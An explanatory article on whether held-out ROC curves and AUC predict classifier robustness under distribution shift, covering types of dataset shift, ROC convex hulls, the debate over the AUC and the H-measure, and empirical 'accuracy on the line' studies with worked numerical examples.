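# Do ROC curves on held-out data predict which models stay robust under distribution shift?

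## ROC curves, the AUC and the ways data can shift

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph that shows how well a classifier separates two classes, such as cancerous and healthy scans or junk and wanted email. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War, psychologists and physicians later adopted it, and it is now a standard way to compare machine-learning models. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, Gneiting and Vogel (2018) counted nearly 8,000 papers that used ROC curves in 2017, compared with fewer than 50 a year up to 1990.

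A developer with several candidate models often draws an ROC curve for each on test data and deploys the model with the best curve. The model then receives data that differ from the test data, for example because a hospital has bought new scanners or spammers have changed their wording. Researchers disagree about whether the earlier curve predicts which model will still do well, partly because "robust" can mean at least four things.

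### From scores to a curve

Most classifiers give each case a score, which should be higher the more likely the case is to be positive. The positive class is the one the user wants to detect, such as cancer, spam or fraud. The user picks a threshold and treats every case that scores above it as positive. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that do. (Physicians call the true positive rate sensitivity, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity.) Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, from the bottom left corner, where no case is above the threshold, to the top right, where every case is. Random guessing gives the diagonal between those corners, and a score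 that separates the two classes perfectly gives a curve through the top left corner.

This example draws an ROC curve from six cases: three positives that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three negatives that score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.75, two of the three positives pass and no negatives do, which puts a point at height 2/3 on the left edge of the graph. At 0.5, the negative that scored 0.7 also passes but no more positives do, so the curve moves right by 1/3. At 0.35, the last positive passes and the curve reaches the top, where it stays. The area under the curve is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/9, or about 0.889.

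That area is the AUC. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The three positives and three negatives in the example make nine pairs, and the positive scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9. In the ninth pair, the positive scores 0.4 and the negative 0.7. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Medical papers often call the AUC the AUROC or c-statistic.

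Counting pairs also shows that the AUC doesn't depend on the number of positives and negatives, or on the scores beyond their order. If each negative is duplicated, the positive scores higher in sixteen of the eighteen pairs, so the AUC stays at 0.889. As *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) notes, only a change in the inputs within the classes can move the AUC. Squaring all six scores turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.4 into 0.16 but keeps their order, so the AUC stays the same.

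Squaring the scores can harm a model's calibration, though. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 turn out positive. Squaring would change those scores to 0.81, which is too low. Calibration matters a lot to a doctor deciding whether a 3% chance of cancer justifies a biopsy, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) objects to the AUC in medicine partly because it "entirely disregards calibration".

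Researchers also use the AUC to score detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The positives are then inputs from outside the training distribution, and a high AUC means that the detector separates them well from familiar inputs. This AUC doesn't measure whether a classifier still classifies cases correctly after the data have changed.

### A formula for normally distributed scores

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the AUC has a simple formula. Let the positives have mean μ1 and standard deviation σ1, and the negatives μ0 and σ0. Then

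AUC = Φ((μ1 − μ0)/√(σ1² + σ0²)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.841 and Φ(2) is about 0.977. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) gives the short proof. The AUC is the chance that a random positive score minus a random negative score is above zero. Because the two scores are independent and normal, their difference is also normal, with mean μ1 − μ0 and variance σ1² + σ0².

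If both standard deviations are 1, a gap of 1 between the means gives an AUC of Φ(0.707), about 0.76, and a gap of 2 gives Φ(1.414), about 0.92. *Resolving power* (2023) gives an example where the score is a person's height. Normal curves based on published height figures imply an AUC of 0.906 for telling two groups of people apart.

The formula also shows that two models with the same AUC can have different ROC curves. The negatives still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A gives the positives mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while model B gives them mean 4.47 and standard deviation 3. Both models have an AUC of 0.921. At a false positive rate of 1%, model A catches about 37% of the positives and model B about 76%. At a false positive rate of 30%, model A is ahead, with 93% against 91%. The curves cross, so which model is better depends on the false positive rate the user can accept.

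Real scores need not be normal, but because the curve depends only on their order, the formula still works if some stretching of the scale makes both classes normal at once. This condition is weaker than it sounds, but it can fail. *Model-free posterior inference on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2019) describes a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, trained on two classes with the same centre and very different spread. Apparently no stretching of the scale made both sets of its scores on 10,000 new cases normal. Gneiting and Vogel separately object that, unless the two standard deviations are equal, the assumption of normal scores implies that somewhere on the scale a higher score means a lower chance of being positive. Model B has this defect, since its very lowest scores come mostly from positives. The formula is therefore good for working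 out examples but somewhat risky as a description of any particular model.

### Held-out data

A model can partly memorise its training cases, which inflates its AUC on them. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training and compute the AUC on those. Tsue and colleagues trained a breast-cancer classifier on mammograms from one American and one British source. They put 80% of the patients into training, used 10% to make choices during development and kept 10% for the final test. Splitting by patient keeps images of the same woman from appearing in more than one set.

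All three portions came from the same two sources, a limitation noted in the paper. The test therefore measures how the model performs on new women from the same places as the women in its training data. Source data come from the distribution a model was trained on, and target data come from the distribution it is used on in deployment. The held-out AUC is the model's AUC on source data kept out of training, and the shifted AUC is its AUC on target data.

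The held-out AUC is also only an estimate. In the mammography study's American screening test set, only 102 of the 11,593 exams showed cancer, and the first model's AUC was 0.838, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.792 to 0.878. Two models whose AUCs differ by 0.01 on a test set like this could easily be ranked in the wrong order even before the data shifts. Testing both on the same patients helps but does not remove the problem.

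### Label, covariate and concept shift

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use "dataset shift" for any difference between training and deployment in the joint distribution of a case's inputs, x, and its label, y. They were somewhat exasperated by the existing terminology. One earlier paper, for example, had defined covariate shift as a change in the quantity that other papers held fixed.

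Label shift means that the class frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on equal amounts of spam and ordinary mail, then used where only 10% of messages are spam. The filter's ROC curve does not change, but its predicted probabilities are no longer calibrated. Suppose the filter correctly gave a message a 90% chance of being spam in the balanced data. Messages like it were nine times as common among spam as among ordinary mail. In the new inbox, ordinary mail is nine times as common as spam, so the two factors cancel and the chance is now 50%.

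Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a model that predicts heart attacks from age and blood pressure might be moved from a university town to a town full of pensioners. The patients in the second town are older, but a 70-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk in both.

Concept shift changes the chance of a label given the input. For example, users of an email service might grow tired of newsletters and start marking as junk the ones they used to keep, so the right label changes for some messages even though the messages stay the same. The chance of spam given the message also changed in the label-shift example, from 90% to 50%, but only because the class frequencies changed. Writers reserve the term "concept shift" for changes in the relationship between input and label itself.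 Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate it the hardest of the three types of shift.

They also connect the kinds of shift to cause and effect. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so it is reasonable to expect patients to have the same symptoms whether the disease is rare or common, and label shift is the natural concern. In card fraud, they say, the user's behaviour determines the label, so covariate shift is the natural concern. Nobody can confirm from unlabelled target data alone that a shift is purely of one kind, so an argument about causes is often the best available reason to think it is.

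Data can shift for ordinary reasons. A lender sees repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, so its training data leave out everyone it rejected. Data can also shift over time, when a model is used in a new place, or when an opponent adapts to it. The 2012 paper mostly set aside cases in which the inputs and their relationship to the label change together, on the grounds that they are rarer than the others and too hard to solve. Such cases seem unlikely to be rare in medicine, where a new hospital can have sicker patients, different scanners and different diagnostic habits all at once.

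### Four meanings of "robust"

Suppose that a developer has three models and later learns how each did at a new hospital. The figures are invented.

| Model | Held-out AUC | Shifted AUC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The developer deploys model A because of its held-out AUC. If "robust" means a high AUC after the shift, B was the better choice, though A is not far behind. If it means a small drop in AUC, C is the most robust, even though it is the worst of the three models in both hospitals. People do use the word in this second sense, but the size of the drop can also mislead because the target data may simply be harder. A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 might be doing as well as any model could. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) uses a simulation to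 separate the effect of harder cases from the damage done by the shift. It compares each predictor from the source distribution with an ideal predictor from the target distribution that has access to the same information. Any AUC that even the ideal predictor cannot reach is lost to the difficulty of the cases, and only the gap between the two predictors is damage from the shift.

Someone choosing between models may not care about either number by itself, only whether the models keep the same order. Here they partly do, since A and B swap places but C stays last. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, is 0.5. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, report something close to this for 44 chest X-ray models with source data from the US National Institutes of Health. They transformed the AUCs with the inverse of Φ, which spreads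 out values near 1, and found correlations between held-out and shifted AUC of 0.796, 0.785 and 0.832 on three outside collections. On a fourth, which covers only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.450, and they attribute this to the mismatch between one diagnosis and the fourteen in the source data. These correlations are between values, not ranks, so they are only a rough guide to order. A strong correlation over 44 models is also compatible with the top two changing places, as A and B did.

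A deployed model raises an alarm when a score is above its operating threshold. Suppose again that negatives have a mean score of 0 and positives a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the hospital sets the threshold at 1. The model catches 84% of the positives and raises false alarms on 16% of the negatives. Now a new scanner adds 1 to every score. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.921, and if the scanner affects all the candidate models in the same way, their ranking also stays the same. But the false positive rate at the old threshold rises to 50%. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) makes the same point about evaluation in general, that the AUC can stay the same between two datasets while the scores and the best threshold change. Label shift can also make a threshold unsuitable, even when the scores within each class stay the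 same. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the positives grow from half of all cases to 80%, which changes the threshold that makes the fewest errors.

So a held-out curve can predict one kind of robustness very well and be useless for predicting another. In the scanner example, it predicted the shifted AUC exactly but did not show that the false alarms would triple.

### Three positions

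One position is that ROC comparisons remain valid when class frequencies and error costs change, because the curve depends on neither. On this view, the convex hull of the candidates' curves (the outer boundary around all of them) shows which models are worth keeping. A second position, based on observations of many models, is that a higher AUC before a shift usually means a higher AUC after it. The third is that held-out curves cannot show what determines robustness, such as whether a model relies on a shortcut feature, an input that predicts the label in the source data but not reliably in the target data.

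The first and third positions can both be true, because a pure label shift doesn't change how shortcut features relate to each class. The second and third are harder to reconcile, because their supporters often have the same kinds of shift in mind but expect different results.

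## The case for ROC comparison when class frequencies and error costs change

A bank that builds a fraud detector rarely knows how common fraud will be once the detector is in use, or what each mistake will cost. The fraud rate changes from month to month, and the cost of a false alarm depends on how many staff are free to check it. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, argued that developers should compare ROC curves, which depend on neither number, and wait until deployment to choose a model, rather than guess the numbers and pick the model that does best under the guess.

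They objected to the usual practice of picking the most accurate model. If negatives outnumber positives by 999 to 1, a rule that labels every case negative is 99.9% accurate but detects no positives.

### Why label shift leaves the curve in place

The true positive rate depends only on the distribution of scores among positives, and the false positive rate only on the distribution among negatives. Label shift changes neither distribution, so both rates stay the same at every threshold and the ROC curve does not change.

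Suppose model A, at a fixed threshold, catches 60% of positives and raises false alarms on 5% of negatives. Among 1,000 cases with 100 positives, it catches 60 and raises 45 false alarms. If 300 of the 1,000 are positive instead, it catches 180 and raises 35 false alarms. Its accuracy falls from 91.5% to 84.5%, while the share of its alarms that are correct rises from 57% to 84%. Its point on the ROC graph is (0.05, 0.60) both times.

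The class balance of a test set is often artificial. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) describes a widely used set of DNA sequences in which half the cases are positive, although the ratio in real DNA is closer to one to twenty. A developer can still measure an ROC curve on such data and use it where positives are much rarer, as long as the positives and negatives themselves are typical.

### Equal-cost lines

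Choosing between two points on the graph does require frequencies and costs. Let p be the share of cases that are positive, c_FN the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. The model misses a share 1 − TPR of the positives and raises false alarms on a share FPR of the negatives, where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. The expected cost per case is then

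p(1 − TPR)c_FN + (1 − p)FPR·c_FP.

A hypothetical model B catches 95% of positives but raises false alarms on 30% of negatives. If a miss costs 5 and a false alarm costs 1, then at 10% positives, model A costs 0.1 × 0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.245 per case. The same formula gives the other costs.

| Share of positives | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.245 | 0.295 |
| 12.5% | 0.294 | 0.294 |
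| 30% | 0.635 | 0.285 |

Neither model changed between the rows, but the better choice did. To find where two models tie, set their expected costs equal and rearrange:

(TPR_B − TPR_A)/(FPR_B − FPR_A) = (1 − p)c_FP/(p·c_FN).

The left side is the slope of the line from A to B on the ROC graph, which is 0.35/0.25 = 1.4. The right side depends only on the deployment conditions, and it equals 1.4 when p is 12.5%. Provost and Fawcett call any line whose slope equals the right side an iso-performance line. All points on it have the same expected cost, and parallel lines further up and to the left have lower costs. The lines get steeper when positives become rarer, which favours A, and flatter when positives become more common, which favours B.

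Frequencies and costs affect the choice only through this slope, so a change in costs can have the same effect as a change in frequencies. At 10% positives, for example, B has the lower expected cost when a miss costs more than about 6.4 times as much as a false alarm.

### Dominance and the convex hull

The choice would be easy if one model dominated the other, with an ROC curve at or above the other's everywhere. For any point on the lower curve, the upper curve would have a point with the same false positive rate and at least as high a true positive rate. That point's expected cost would be no higher, whatever the class frequencies and error costs.

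Dominance seems to be rare. Provost and Fawcett examined Andrew Bradley's published ROC curves for six learning methods on six medical data sets and found no dominant method on any of them. In their own work with Ron Kohavi, they found a dominant method on only one of ten other data sets. On a set of satellite images, the best method changed six times as the slope increased. Some of the curves were very close together, so a few of these crossings could be noise. But Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives a good reason to expect crossings. Developers often improve a model in small steps, so they compare versions with similar curves, and one of two similar curves is unlikely to be higher everywhere.

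When curves cross, a developer can still rule out some models with the convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the candidates' points and the bottom-left and top-right corners of the graph. These corners represent never raising an alarm and always raising one, respectively. Only the upper edge of the hull matters, and in the example it runs from (0, 0) through A and B to (1, 1).

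Suppose there is also a model C at (0.15, 0.70). C never has the lowest expected cost, whatever the class frequencies and error costs, because it lies below the line from A to B, which has a true positive rate of 0.74 at a false positive rate of 0.15. This is true even though neither A nor B dominates C, which catches more positives than A and raises fewer false alarms than B.

C lies below the hull, so it never has the lowest expected cost under any deployment conditions. Those conditions set the slope of a line, and as the line moves in from the top left of the graph, the first point it touches has the lowest expected cost. That point is always a corner of the hull (or two corners at once, if they tie), because for any point below the hull, some corner lies on a line with a lower expected cost. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, never raising an alarm has the lowest expected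 cost below about 1.6% positives, A has the lowest from there to 12.5%, and B from 12.5% to about 74%. Above that, treating every case as positive has the lowest expected cost.

Provost and Fawcett define a robust classifier as one that does at least as well as the best of the known candidates under any class frequencies and error costs. A single model usually can't meet this definition, but they showed that a hybrid of several models can. The developer stores only the models on the ROC convex hull. At deployment, the user estimates the frequencies and costs, calculates the slope they imply and switches to the model at the matching corner of the hull. Because the definition compares the hybrid only with known candidates, the hybrid can be robust in this sense and still perform poorly.

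The user doesn't need exact class frequencies or error costs. In one of their examples, negatives are five times as common as positives, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, and a miss costs between $200 and $250. The slope is then between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same model was best throughout that range, and only its threshold needed adjusting. For slopes between 0.5 and 3, each of three models was best in part of the range, so better estimates would be worth getting. A user with no estimates can move along the hull by trial and error, left if there are too many false alarms and right if the system finds too few cases.

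The hybrid can even beat every model in it. Suppose a clinic can't accept a false positive rate above 15%. This rules out B. A catches 60% of positives and C catches 70%. If the clinic instead uses B's answer for a random 40% of patients and A's for the rest, it catches 74% of positives with a false positive rate of exactly 15%. Patients might object to a diagnosis that depends partly on chance.

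### Why the AUC is not enough when curves cross

The AUC reduces the whole curve to one number and loses the information that the hull uses. If A and B give only yes-or-no answers, joining each point to the two corners gives a curve with area (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is 0.775 for A and 0.825 for B. A developer who looked only at the AUC would choose B and, at 10% positives, incur error costs 20% higher than with A. The area under the hull is 0.891, and Provost and Fawcett note that no candidate can have a higher AUC than the hybrid.

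Two models can also have the same AUC and suit different users. Provost and Fawcett imagine 100 cases, half of them positive. One model recognises 20 of the positives and puts them at the top of its list, with everything else in random order. Another recognises 20 of the negatives and puts them at the bottom, again with the rest in random order. Both have an AUC of 0.7. Staff with time to check fewer than 50 cases should use the first model, and those who can check more than 50 should use the second.

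Drummond and Holte proposed cost curves to make such differences easier to see. When both errors cost 1, the expected cost is simply the error rate, and a point on the ROC graph becomes a straight line:

error rate = FPR + (1 − TPR − FPR)p.

The horizontal axis shows p, the share of positives, and the vertical axis shows the error rate. From p = 0 to p = 1, model A's line rises from 0.05 to 0.40 and model B's falls from 0.30 to 0.05. They cross at 41.7% positives. For unequal costs, the user replaces p on the horizontal axis with p·c_FN/(p·c_FN + (1 − p)c_FP) and the error rate on the vertical axis with expected cost, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If false negatives are five times as costly as false positives, 12.5% positives becomes 0.417 on the new horizontal axis, so the two models have equal expected cost there.

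The lowest line at each position forms the lower envelope, which contains the same information as the convex hull. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that the envelope always corresponds to points on the hull, and that a model whose hull dominates another's also dominates on the cost graph. There, a reader can see which model has the lower cost, and by how much, without judging slopes by eye.

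In one example, Drummond and Holte compared a decision tree with a much simpler one-step rule on Japanese credit applications. The two had equal error rates when 44.5% of cases were positive. The simple rule was better above that share and the tree was better below it. The data set has 44.5% positives, so an ordinary comparison of error rates on it would have been roughly a draw and would not have shown that the choice mattered at other class frequencies.

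### Hand's objection to the AUC

Hand agreed that the AUC can mislead when curves cross, but he thought it had a worse flaw. He likened comparing models by AUC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

His argument starts with a user who knows the error costs and picks the threshold with the lowest expected cost. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, that threshold is c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), or 1/6 when a miss costs five times a false alarm. Every cost ratio therefore has its own best threshold. A developer who doesn't know the ratio can average the lowest achievable cost over many ratios, which amounts to averaging over many thresholds. Hand showed that if the thresholds follow the distribution of the model's own scores, and the two error costs add up to 1, this average is

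2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC).

(The derivation requires an ROC curve without dents, so that it coincides with its own hull.) A higher AUC thus means a lower average cost, but the weights in that average come from the model's scores, which differ between models. The more cases a model scores near 1/6, the more weight the five-to-one ratio gets. Hand drew two ROC curves, each with an AUC of 0.75. The AUC put about 70% of the weight on the two errors being equally costly for one curve, and none for the other. This makes little sense, because the harm of missing a fraud doesn't depend on which model missed it.

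Hand's alternative, the H-measure, weights the possible error costs the same way for every model. If c is one error's share of the two costs combined, the default weight is proportional to c(1 − c), which is highest when the errors cost the same and falls to zero when one error accounts for all of the cost. The H-measure ranges from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. For two models of bank customers, the AUCs were 0.567 and 0.591 but the H-measures were 0.038 and 0.035, so the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. Both models were barely better than guessing and Hand reported no margins of error, so the example shows that the measures can disagree but not that this matters much in practice.

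The H-measure also depends on the class frequencies. Hand considered this necessary because the losses depend on them too. It is a drawback under label shift, because the H-measure computed on the source data may rank the models differently from one computed at the new frequencies.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that users always pick the best threshold. They considered a user who picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If all positions on the horizontal axis of the cost graph are equally likely, the expected loss is

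(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

The formula is the same for every model, so the AUC is coherent after all. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4, because many randomly picked thresholds are bad. Flach and colleagues point out that many users have never heard of ROC curves, and that the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on the next. That is fair, but Provost and Fawcett had nearly the opposite user in mind, one who considers the costs when setting a threshold. The reply therefore justifies the AUC mostly as a measure of how well models do when users ignore those costs.

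Their stronger point is that the H-measure is a variation on the area under the cost curve, which Drummond and Holte had already described. The H-measure uses different weights, which Hand himself called arbitrary, and, unlike the area under the cost curve, it depends on class frequencies.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, answered that the incoherence doesn't depend on costs. It also appears if one averages plain accuracy over possible thresholds, since the AUC still implies different beliefs about the threshold for different models. They allowed an exception for screening, where a clinic follows up a fixed share of patients and takes those with the highest scores, so there is good reason for the threshold to differ between models. But using the AUC treats every share as equally likely, so that the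 clinic might as easily follow up 95% of its patients as 5%. They thought this assumption was rarely if ever appropriate.

A version of the objection applies directly to label shift. For a calibrated model, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* interprets the AUC as accuracy averaged over a range of class frequencies, with weights that again depend on the model's own scores. The AUC therefore reflects performance under label shift, but averaged over frequencies that nobody chose. The most practical advice in this dispute comes from Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), who recommend assuming a method of setting thresholds that fits the information the user will have, then comparing the models' expected losses under that method.

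The dispute doesn't affect Provost and Fawcett's argument, because they don't need an average. If one curve dominates another, none of the AUC, the H-measure and the area under the cost curve will rank the dominated model higher. If the curves cross, the user can read from the convex hull which model is better for the relevant class frequencies and error costs.

### What the hull guarantees

For any class frequencies and error costs, the hybrid is guaranteed to have an expected cost no higher than the best candidate's, provided that the scores within each class keep the distribution they had in the test data. Drummond and Holte explicitly state this condition, which Webb and Ting had questioned.

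The guarantee also assumes that the curves are estimated accurately and that every miss has the same cost. Equal costs are doubtful for fraud, where some thefts are far larger than others, although Provost and Fawcett suggest counting expensive cases several times to allow for this. The user must also be free to switch models and thresholds, so the guarantee offers no protection when scores drift and nobody adjusts the threshold.

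The main condition can also easily fail in fraud detection. If the same kinds of fraud become more common, the hull still identifies the best model. But fraudsters also change their methods, and customers change how they spend. Suppose that new spending habits raise A's false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.35 and leave B unchanged. B now dominates A. At 10% positives, a user relying on the old hull would still choose A, at a cost of 0.515 per case instead of 0.295 with B.

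## The case that models with a higher AUC before a shift keep a higher AUC after it

Provost and Fawcett's guarantee no longer holds once the scores within a class change, as they did when new spending habits raised model A's false alarms. The second position is that models usually keep their ranking anyway. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained many models, tested each before and after a shift, and checked whether the better ones stayed ahead. Most of these experiments measured accuracy, and only a few measured AUC.

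### Accuracy on the line

Older theory gave little reason to expect stable rankings. It guarantees that a model's accuracy on source data differs from its accuracy on target data by at most d, a measure of the distance between the two distributions. If d is 0.2, a model with 90% accuracy on source data could have anywhere from 70% to 100% on target data, and a model with 85% could have anywhere from 65% to 100%, so their ranking could reverse.

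For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out source data and on shifted data. They plotted one accuracy against the other on the probit scale, applying the inverse of Φ to both, so an accuracy of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. For many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

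| Source data | Target data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a test set rebuilt in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (a larger photograph collection) | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
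| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 63 | 0.536 |

The rebuilt test sets are mild shifts, since their makers tried to copy the original procedure. The satellite images are closer to a real deployment, because Miller and colleagues tested the models on images from later years and scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst.

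The lines didn't follow the diagonal because models typically lost accuracy under the shift, but held-out accuracy predicted the size of the loss. Longer training, more training data and different settings moved models along the line rather than off it, even with as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 as training data. This is the paper's most useful finding for developers, because it means ordinary improvements on held-out data carried over to the shifted data.

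Pretraining complicates this somewhat. The pretrained models had learned from another large data set, ImageNet, before they were trained on the source data. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, they were better before and after the shift and stayed on the same line as the other models. On the wildlife photographs they formed a separate line, so a developer comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch couldn't have used a single line to predict which would do better after the shift. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which helps with cameras at new sites, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above.

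### Why there might be a line

They also explain a simple case mathematically. Two classes are equally common, and each input is a list of d numbers. Positives are normally distributed around a mean vector μ and negatives around −μ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the d numbers, with weights θ, and predicts positive if the sum is above zero. If m is the distance from μ to the classifier's boundary, its accuracy is Φ(m/σ).

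The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a vector of length β in a random direction, and multiplies σ by γ. The accuracy after the shift then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + e.

The error e depends on how far the random vector points along θ. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so e is close to zero, and its likely size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. All linear classifiers therefore lie near one line through the origin, with slope α/γ. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, nearest-neighbour classifiers also fell near the line, although the proof doesn't cover them.

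Miller and colleagues state the result for accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to the AUC. The classifier's scores are normal in each class, with means 2m apart, so the formula for normal scores gives an AUC of Φ(√2 × m/σ). On the probit scale, the AUC is √2 times the accuracy, both before and after the shift. The AUCs must therefore also lie near a line, with the same slope as the line for accuracy, and a model with a clearly higher held-out AUC still has a higher AUC after the shift.

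The explanation assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the models. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the models can choose a direction that breaks the pattern. A spammer does roughly this by rewording messages until they get past the filter. Pretraining data can also contain information about the shift, which could put pretrained models above the line.

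The theory also assumes that the shift changes only the size of the variation in the data and keeps its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was only 0.44 with plain random noise, but 0.93 with noise that varied from pixel to pixel in the same pattern as the photographs. So the theory's prediction was correct for real images, though only on one data set, and the theory doesn't explain why artificial fog preserves the line so well.

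### Where the line breaks down

The most worrying exception in the 2021 paper is Camelyon17, a medical dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, where models classify whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, and strong data augmentation (training on artificially altered copies of the images) only reduced it.

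The AUCs may have varied less than the accuracies did. In the earlier scanner example, adding 3 to every score instead of 1 would cut accuracy from 84% to 51% (with balanced classes) without changing the AUC. Some of the models near 50% may have failed in this way, and others may have lost the ability to tell the classes apart, but we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

In 2022, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues found many more exceptions in a larger study, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine types, all pretrained on ImageNet. They formed 172 pairs of source and target data from 36 image data sets and compared accuracy before and after the shift on each pair. They describe four patterns.

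- On some pairs, such as clip art to sketches, shifted accuracy rose steadily with held-out accuracy, as Miller and colleagues had found.
- On others, such as sketches to photographs, models with nearly the same held-out accuracy, in most cases close to 100%, differed widely after the shift.
- On infographics to quick drawings, every model did badly after the shift, whatever its held-out accuracy.
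- Between two of the locations in a wildlife data set, the two accuracies had almost no relationship.

When every model fails after a shift, the choice of model hardly matters. It is worse for someone choosing a model when the models tie on held-out data and then separate after the shift, because the choice matters a great deal and the held-out results don't help with it. Wenzel and colleagues doubt that such ties arise just because the source task was too easy to tell good networks from bad ones. In that case the same networks should have come out on top after every such shift, but the order seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next.

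They still recommend choosing the model with the highest held-out accuracy. No other measurement on the source data predicted shifted accuracy better, and they never saw a pair on which higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy after the shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later found this reversal in subsets of standard shifted test sets (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). Accuracy on other shifted data was a better predictor than held-out accuracy, so a developer who can get labelled cases from a second hospital should use them, even if the model will be deployed at a third.

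The averages for the nine network types look much more orderly than the individual pairs. DeiT, a type of vision transformer, had the lowest average error before the shift (10.1%) and after it (36.4%). DenseNet169, an older convolutional network, had the highest both times (14.5% and 44.3%). Apart from ties, the nine types stayed in the same order. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, but the overall order is hard to attribute to chance. Held-out accuracy therefore seems to be a good guide to which type of network does better across many shifts, but a much less certain one for a particular hospital.

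### What a line would mean for the AUC

Suppose the AUCs of ordinary models under some shift lie on a line with slope 0.5 and intercept 0 on the probit scale. In the simple Gaussian case, this happens when noise doubles the spread of the inputs but leaves the class means unchanged. Two models have held-out AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80.

| Held-out AUC | On the probit scale | Halved | Shifted AUC | Drop |
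|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.282 | 0.641 | 0.739 | 0.161 |
| 0.80 | 0.842 | 0.421 | 0.663 | 0.137 |

The better model loses more AUC under the shift but stays ahead. Any rising line that relates AUC before the shift to AUC after it keeps the models in the same order, however shallow the line is.

Real models scatter around the line, and that scatter matters more when the slope is shallow. On the probit scale, the shift shrinks the gap between the two models from 0.44 to 0.22. If each model strays from the line independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on that scale, the weaker one overtakes the better one about 6% of the time. Models that start closer together swap ranks more often.

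Effective robustness measures how far a model lies above the line. If the line has slope a and intercept b, then

effective robustness = shifted AUC − Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(held-out AUC) + b).

Both models in the table have an effective robustness of zero because their shifted AUCs match the values predicted from their held-out AUCs, even though they lost different amounts of AUC. A third model with a held-out AUC of 0.80 and a shifted AUC of 0.75 has an effective robustness of 0.087, and its AUC after the shift is higher than that of the model that started at 0.90. Researchers usually apply the same formula to accuracy.

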